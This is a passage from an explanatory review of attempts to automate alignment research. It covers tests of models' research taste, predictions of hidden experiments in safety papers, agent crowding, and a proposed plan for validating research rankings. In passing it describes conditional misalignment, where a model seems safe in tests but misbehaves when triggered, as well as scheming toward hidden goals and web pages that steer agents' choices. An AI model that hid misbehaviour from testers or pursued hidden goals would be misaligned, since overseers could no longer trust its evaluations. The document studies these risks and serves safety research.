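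The comparison with people is not quite even. Readers of *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models had not, and that the models could not search the web. One author agreed that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed their judgements. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. They spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

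The labels are researchers' opinions, because nobody carried out the proposals. A model could match them perfectly while repeating the researchers' mistakes, or score badly because it accounted for something they missed. Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions and traced 23% of disagreements to different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. Experiments could settle whether a technique works, but not how much novelty should count. In 9% of cases, one researcher did not know about relevant earlier work, so missing literature affects human judges too.

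The results cover models released up to the summer of 2026. Two of the newest, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to chance. Claude Opus 5.5, which led TasteVal, was not tested, so the results may understate what current models can do.

### Recovering hidden experiments

In another 2026 study, researchers gave seven models only the main finding from each of four recent safety papers and asked them to predict the missing experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 divided each paper into claims and judged whether a proposal matched one of the hidden claims. The table shows the results when models could make up to 64 proposals in each of four runs.

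| Paper | Hidden claims | Recovered by at least one model | Best average for a single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Spec Midtraining* | 8 | 8 | 6.5 |
| *Prefill Awareness* | 12 | 10 | 8.8 |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 9 | 7 | 5.2 |
| *Conditional Misalignment* | 7 | 2 | 2.0 |

The models relied heavily on many attempts. On *Model Spec Midtraining*, GPT-5.4 recovered an average of 6.5 claims with 64 proposals but only 2.0 with four. Most research teams could not run 64 follow-up experiments, so they would also need to know which to run first.

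The models scored low on *Conditional Misalignment* because none of them recovered five of its claims, all about inoculation prompting, a technique that asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it afterwards. The paper's main finding is that a model trained on a mixture of harmless and harmful answers can look safe in ordinary tests, yet misbehave when a prompt resembles the harmful part of its training data. The models suggested other reasonable experiments, such as checking whether a tester who had not seen the training data could discover what triggers the misbehaviour. The test counted these suggestions as misses, just as tests against later papers penalise good ideas that nobody pursued.

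The study also had trouble finding out whether the models remembered the papers. In the first probe, the researchers showed each model the shortened paper and asked whether it recognised the paper or could recall the missing experiments. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared to recognise *Alignment Pretraining*, so the researchers excluded both from the combined count for that paper. But a reader noticed that Haiku 4.5 had come out in October 2025, at least two months before the paper. According to Sonnet 4.6's documentation, its training data ended in May 2025. Neither model could have remembered the paper, so both had most likely made up the memory.

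The researchers then gave the models only the titles and asked them to name the authors. In four attempts each, no model named any of *Alignment Pretraining*'s six authors. Three models named four of *Conditional Misalignment*'s five authors, but those four had written a well-known earlier paper on a closely related subject, and all three missed the new co-author. GPT-5.4 named one of those four. The remaining correct guesses were common surnames, Li and Wang.

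This second probe makes it less likely that memory inflated the scores, but a model could remember an experiment without knowing who ran it. The reader who found the error suggested giving a model the title and authors and asking for everything it remembers about the paper. Asking a model trained before the paper existed the same thing would show how much a model can infer from the title.

### Attention and safety value

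Forecasts of topics and citations estimate how much attention a direction will receive, which may be only weakly related to how much it reduces risk. Researchers tend to work on problems that have a convenient benchmark. A rare failure that nobody can yet measure might matter more but attract hardly any papers.

Models also may not be good at forecasting which research will get attention. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* tested whether three leading models of late 2025 could predict which of 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models would gain citations fastest. The models compared short descriptions of the papers two at a time. All three did poorly, even though much of the citation record was public before the models were released, so any leakage would have helped them. The researchers call citation speed a flawed measure of taste. It is also a flawed measure for safety,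 because people can cite a technique for making models more capable as readily as one for making them safer.

### Alignment work outside the journals

A forecasting program that reads only journals and preprints would miss much of what alignment researchers read. For example, of the first 15 references, alphabetically, in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), eight are forum posts, online essays, company blog posts, safety reports on particular models, and a podcast. A database of scholarly papers would probably lack these eight. The other seven are five preprints, a journal article and a 1962 research memorandum.

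One reference list is weak evidence, especially when it comes from a strategy paper, since technical papers may cite more conventional sources. A better measure would be the share of works cited in a hundred recent alignment papers that appear in OpenAlex, the catalogue behind several of the concept networks. The Alignment Journal, which is peer-reviewed and now open for submissions, may bring more of the field into such databases.

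Unpublished work is harder to count. Wen and colleagues note that researchers usually publish their successes and leave out the promising ideas that failed. Ideas also circulate before any paper exists. For example, researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute wrote the 93 project proposals that Baig and colleagues used as starting material for TASTE. An AI system could rank a direction highly because it looks neglected, even though a laboratory has already tried it and given up. In materials science, scientists recognised nearly a quarter of a program's suggestions as already published, but some of the equivalent cases in alignment research would be impossible to find without asking the laboratories.

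Automated research could reduce this problem if laboratories shared their agents' logs. Agents record every failed attempt by default, so others could avoid repeating the same work.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A topic forecast normally has little effect on what scientists do. That changes if AI agents choose their projects from the forecast and then publish the papers used to check it.

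Suppose a program ranks 20 directions at random, and each has a 20% chance of attracting a paper within a year. Agents read the ranking and write a paper on each of the top five. Of the other 15 directions, three attract papers by chance. Pairing each of the eight directions that now have papers with each of the 12 that don't gives 96 comparisons. The top five rank higher in all 60 of theirs, and the other three rank higher in half of theirs, or 18 on average. The AUC is therefore 78/96, or 0.81, even though the ranking was random.

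Agents can also choose the same projects without reading a ranking. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) reports that when 120 agents each chose an AI safety project, they were as crowded as if they had split evenly over about 60 projects. At that level, about 119 of the 7,140 possible pairs of agents would share a project. When the agents instead listed options, weighted them by promise and drew one at random, they were as spread out as if there had been about 890 projects, which would leave about eight such pairs. Fantl could not measure whether the random draw led to worse projects.

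Web pages can influence these choices too. Fantl changed agents' search results to include a link to a page that recommended the random draw. Changing only the page's title raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that followed the method from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. A page that ranked research directions might steer agents in the same way. But the effect depends on what an agent is looking for, because OpenAI's agents never opened the page in 221 attempts when they were reviewing literature.

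Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, found similar crowding in other fields. They generated 219,655 ideas using five agent systems and five language models. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same areas, stayed closer to the literature the agents had started from, and were less like the research that people went on to do. In the August alignment study, 98% of the methods that agents proposed for sycophancy used the same published technique. Agents may agree on a direction only because they share training data and a reading list, so their agreement can be mistaken for independent support. The loss of diversity in PreScience's simulated year of research suggests the problem could grow as agents read one another's papers.

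Someone testing a forecast could keep the ranking secret until the outcome is known, or count only papers by people and agents who had not seen the ranking. Neither precaution removes the agreement that shared training produces between the forecasting model and research agents, so the tester should also report results for human papers separately.

### The case that automated alignment is hard

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps show that the next generation is safe. The agents' research produces an estimate of the probability that the next system is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

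The argument starts from the fact that researchers cannot safely release a powerful system to see whether it causes harm. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much each one reveals about real-world behaviour. Human judgement on such questions is often systematically wrong, so agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes people fail to notice. They may also make mistakes no human would make, or give arguments people cannot follow.

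Correct results can still lead to a wrong conclusion if researchers combine them badly. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a system is scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence. The probability is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%, which is roughly 50 times higher.

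The choice of directions affects how serious this error becomes. If an AI system steers every project towards one theory, it produces many papers that could all fail if that theory is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research among the important tasks that are hard to check, because it requires judging both whether each direction is worthwhile and whether the collection is broad enough. In most sciences, later experiments expose bad choices, but alignment researchers might discover them only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

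Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, which predates this paper. He wrote that much empirical alignment research looks like normal science. He expects strong commercial incentives to solve the problem of evaluating AI work, since that problem holds back automation in many industries. But he adds that the solutions might arrive too late, and that mistakes in alignment may do more harm than mistakes elsewhere.

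In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides the work into running experiments, conceptual work on what to aim for and how to measure it, and direct work on making a particular system more aligned. He considers experiments the most obvious fit for current AI. Chen and colleagues likewise cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument as a reason to automate tasks where benchmarks fixed in advance show whether a method works.

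Anthropic's more ambitious hope is that agents will find a weak-to-strong method that works across many subjects, which researchers could then use to train agents on tasks that people cannot check well. The mixed results on coding and the lack of improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 mean that no such method exists yet, but they do not rule one out.

The two sides disagree more about how much of alignment research resembles the August study than about current results. The hopeful view is best supported for experiments with trustworthy scores. It has much less support for choosing what to study, where the evidence is mainly a few small tests against human preferences and published papers.

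Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on completed research projects whose results came out after the agents' training data ended. These tests would be backtests, so they would need the same checks for leakage and missing literature as tests of topic forecasts. They would also cover only projects that somebody chose to carry out.

### A validation plan for 20 directions

A more informative test would fund projects that the AI system did not favour. Suppose a system ranks 20 possible alignment projects, some proposed by people and some by AI. Each would take one researcher four months, with up to $15,000 a month for computing, about the size of the project proposals behind TASTE. The costs below assume that researchers are paid $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid theirs.

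| Step | What it would reveal | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the record | what the system could have known | $6,000 |
| Search for earlier work | which directions are already taken | $12,000 |
| Register the ranking | whether the system gives a stable answer, which nobody can change later | under $1,000 |
| Compare with popularity and expert rankings | whether the system adds anything to simpler methods | $15,000 |
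| Fund 12 projects, six of them ranked low | whether low-ranked directions are really worse | $1.9 million |
| Judge the results blind | whether the ranking predicted useful work | $18,000 |

Freezing the record in an archive would take one person about a week. The archive should include forum posts, company reports and any unpublished results that laboratories are willing to share, each with the date it became available. The system should use only this archive, with no live web search.

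**The search for earlier work** is limited to four hours per direction. To measure how often it misses earlier work, the organisers could include a few directions that they know a laboratory has already tried. Before the system ranks the directions, they should replace any that are found to have been tried already.

**To register the ranking**, the organisers could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that hides the file's contents but can later prove that the file has not changed. The ranking should stay secret because it could influence other researchers and agents. The system should rank the directions several times, with the list presented in a different order each time, since models in TASTE changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when two proposals swapped places. If the rankings vary widely, testing one of them would be of little use.

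The popularity ranking could count recent papers and posts on each direction. For the expert ranking, ten researchers would spend half an hour on each direction, three times as long as in TASTE. If the AI ranking is almost identical to the popularity ranking, no result could show that the system was better than counting papers, so the organisers can stop after spending about $34,000.

Funding the projects would account for nearly all of the cost, at about $60,000 per project for computing and $100,000 for the researcher. The organisers would draw six projects at random from the system's top ten and six from its bottom ten, without telling the researchers which were which. If they funded only the top ten, they could never discover that the system had rejected something valuable. They could give extra weight in the draw to directions on which the system and the experts disagree, because a success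 that both predicted would not show which of them predicts better.

AI agents could do some of the projects far more cheaply, since the April run that reached a PGR of 0.97 cost about $18,000. But relying on agents would favour directions with a score they can improve and leave out many where judgement matters most.

In the blind judging, five judges have two hours for each report and should not know the rankings or who proposed the project. Before the projects start, they should agree on what counts as useful, such as a result that would change how a company trains or releases a model. A clear negative result should be able to score well. The organisers could also include a report with a deliberate but subtle error. If most judges miss it, their high ratings of other reports are less reliable.

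Twelve projects are enough to detect only a large difference between the groups. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point within each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±1.3 points. A second round with 12 new projects would cost another $2 million and narrow the interval to about ±0.8 points.
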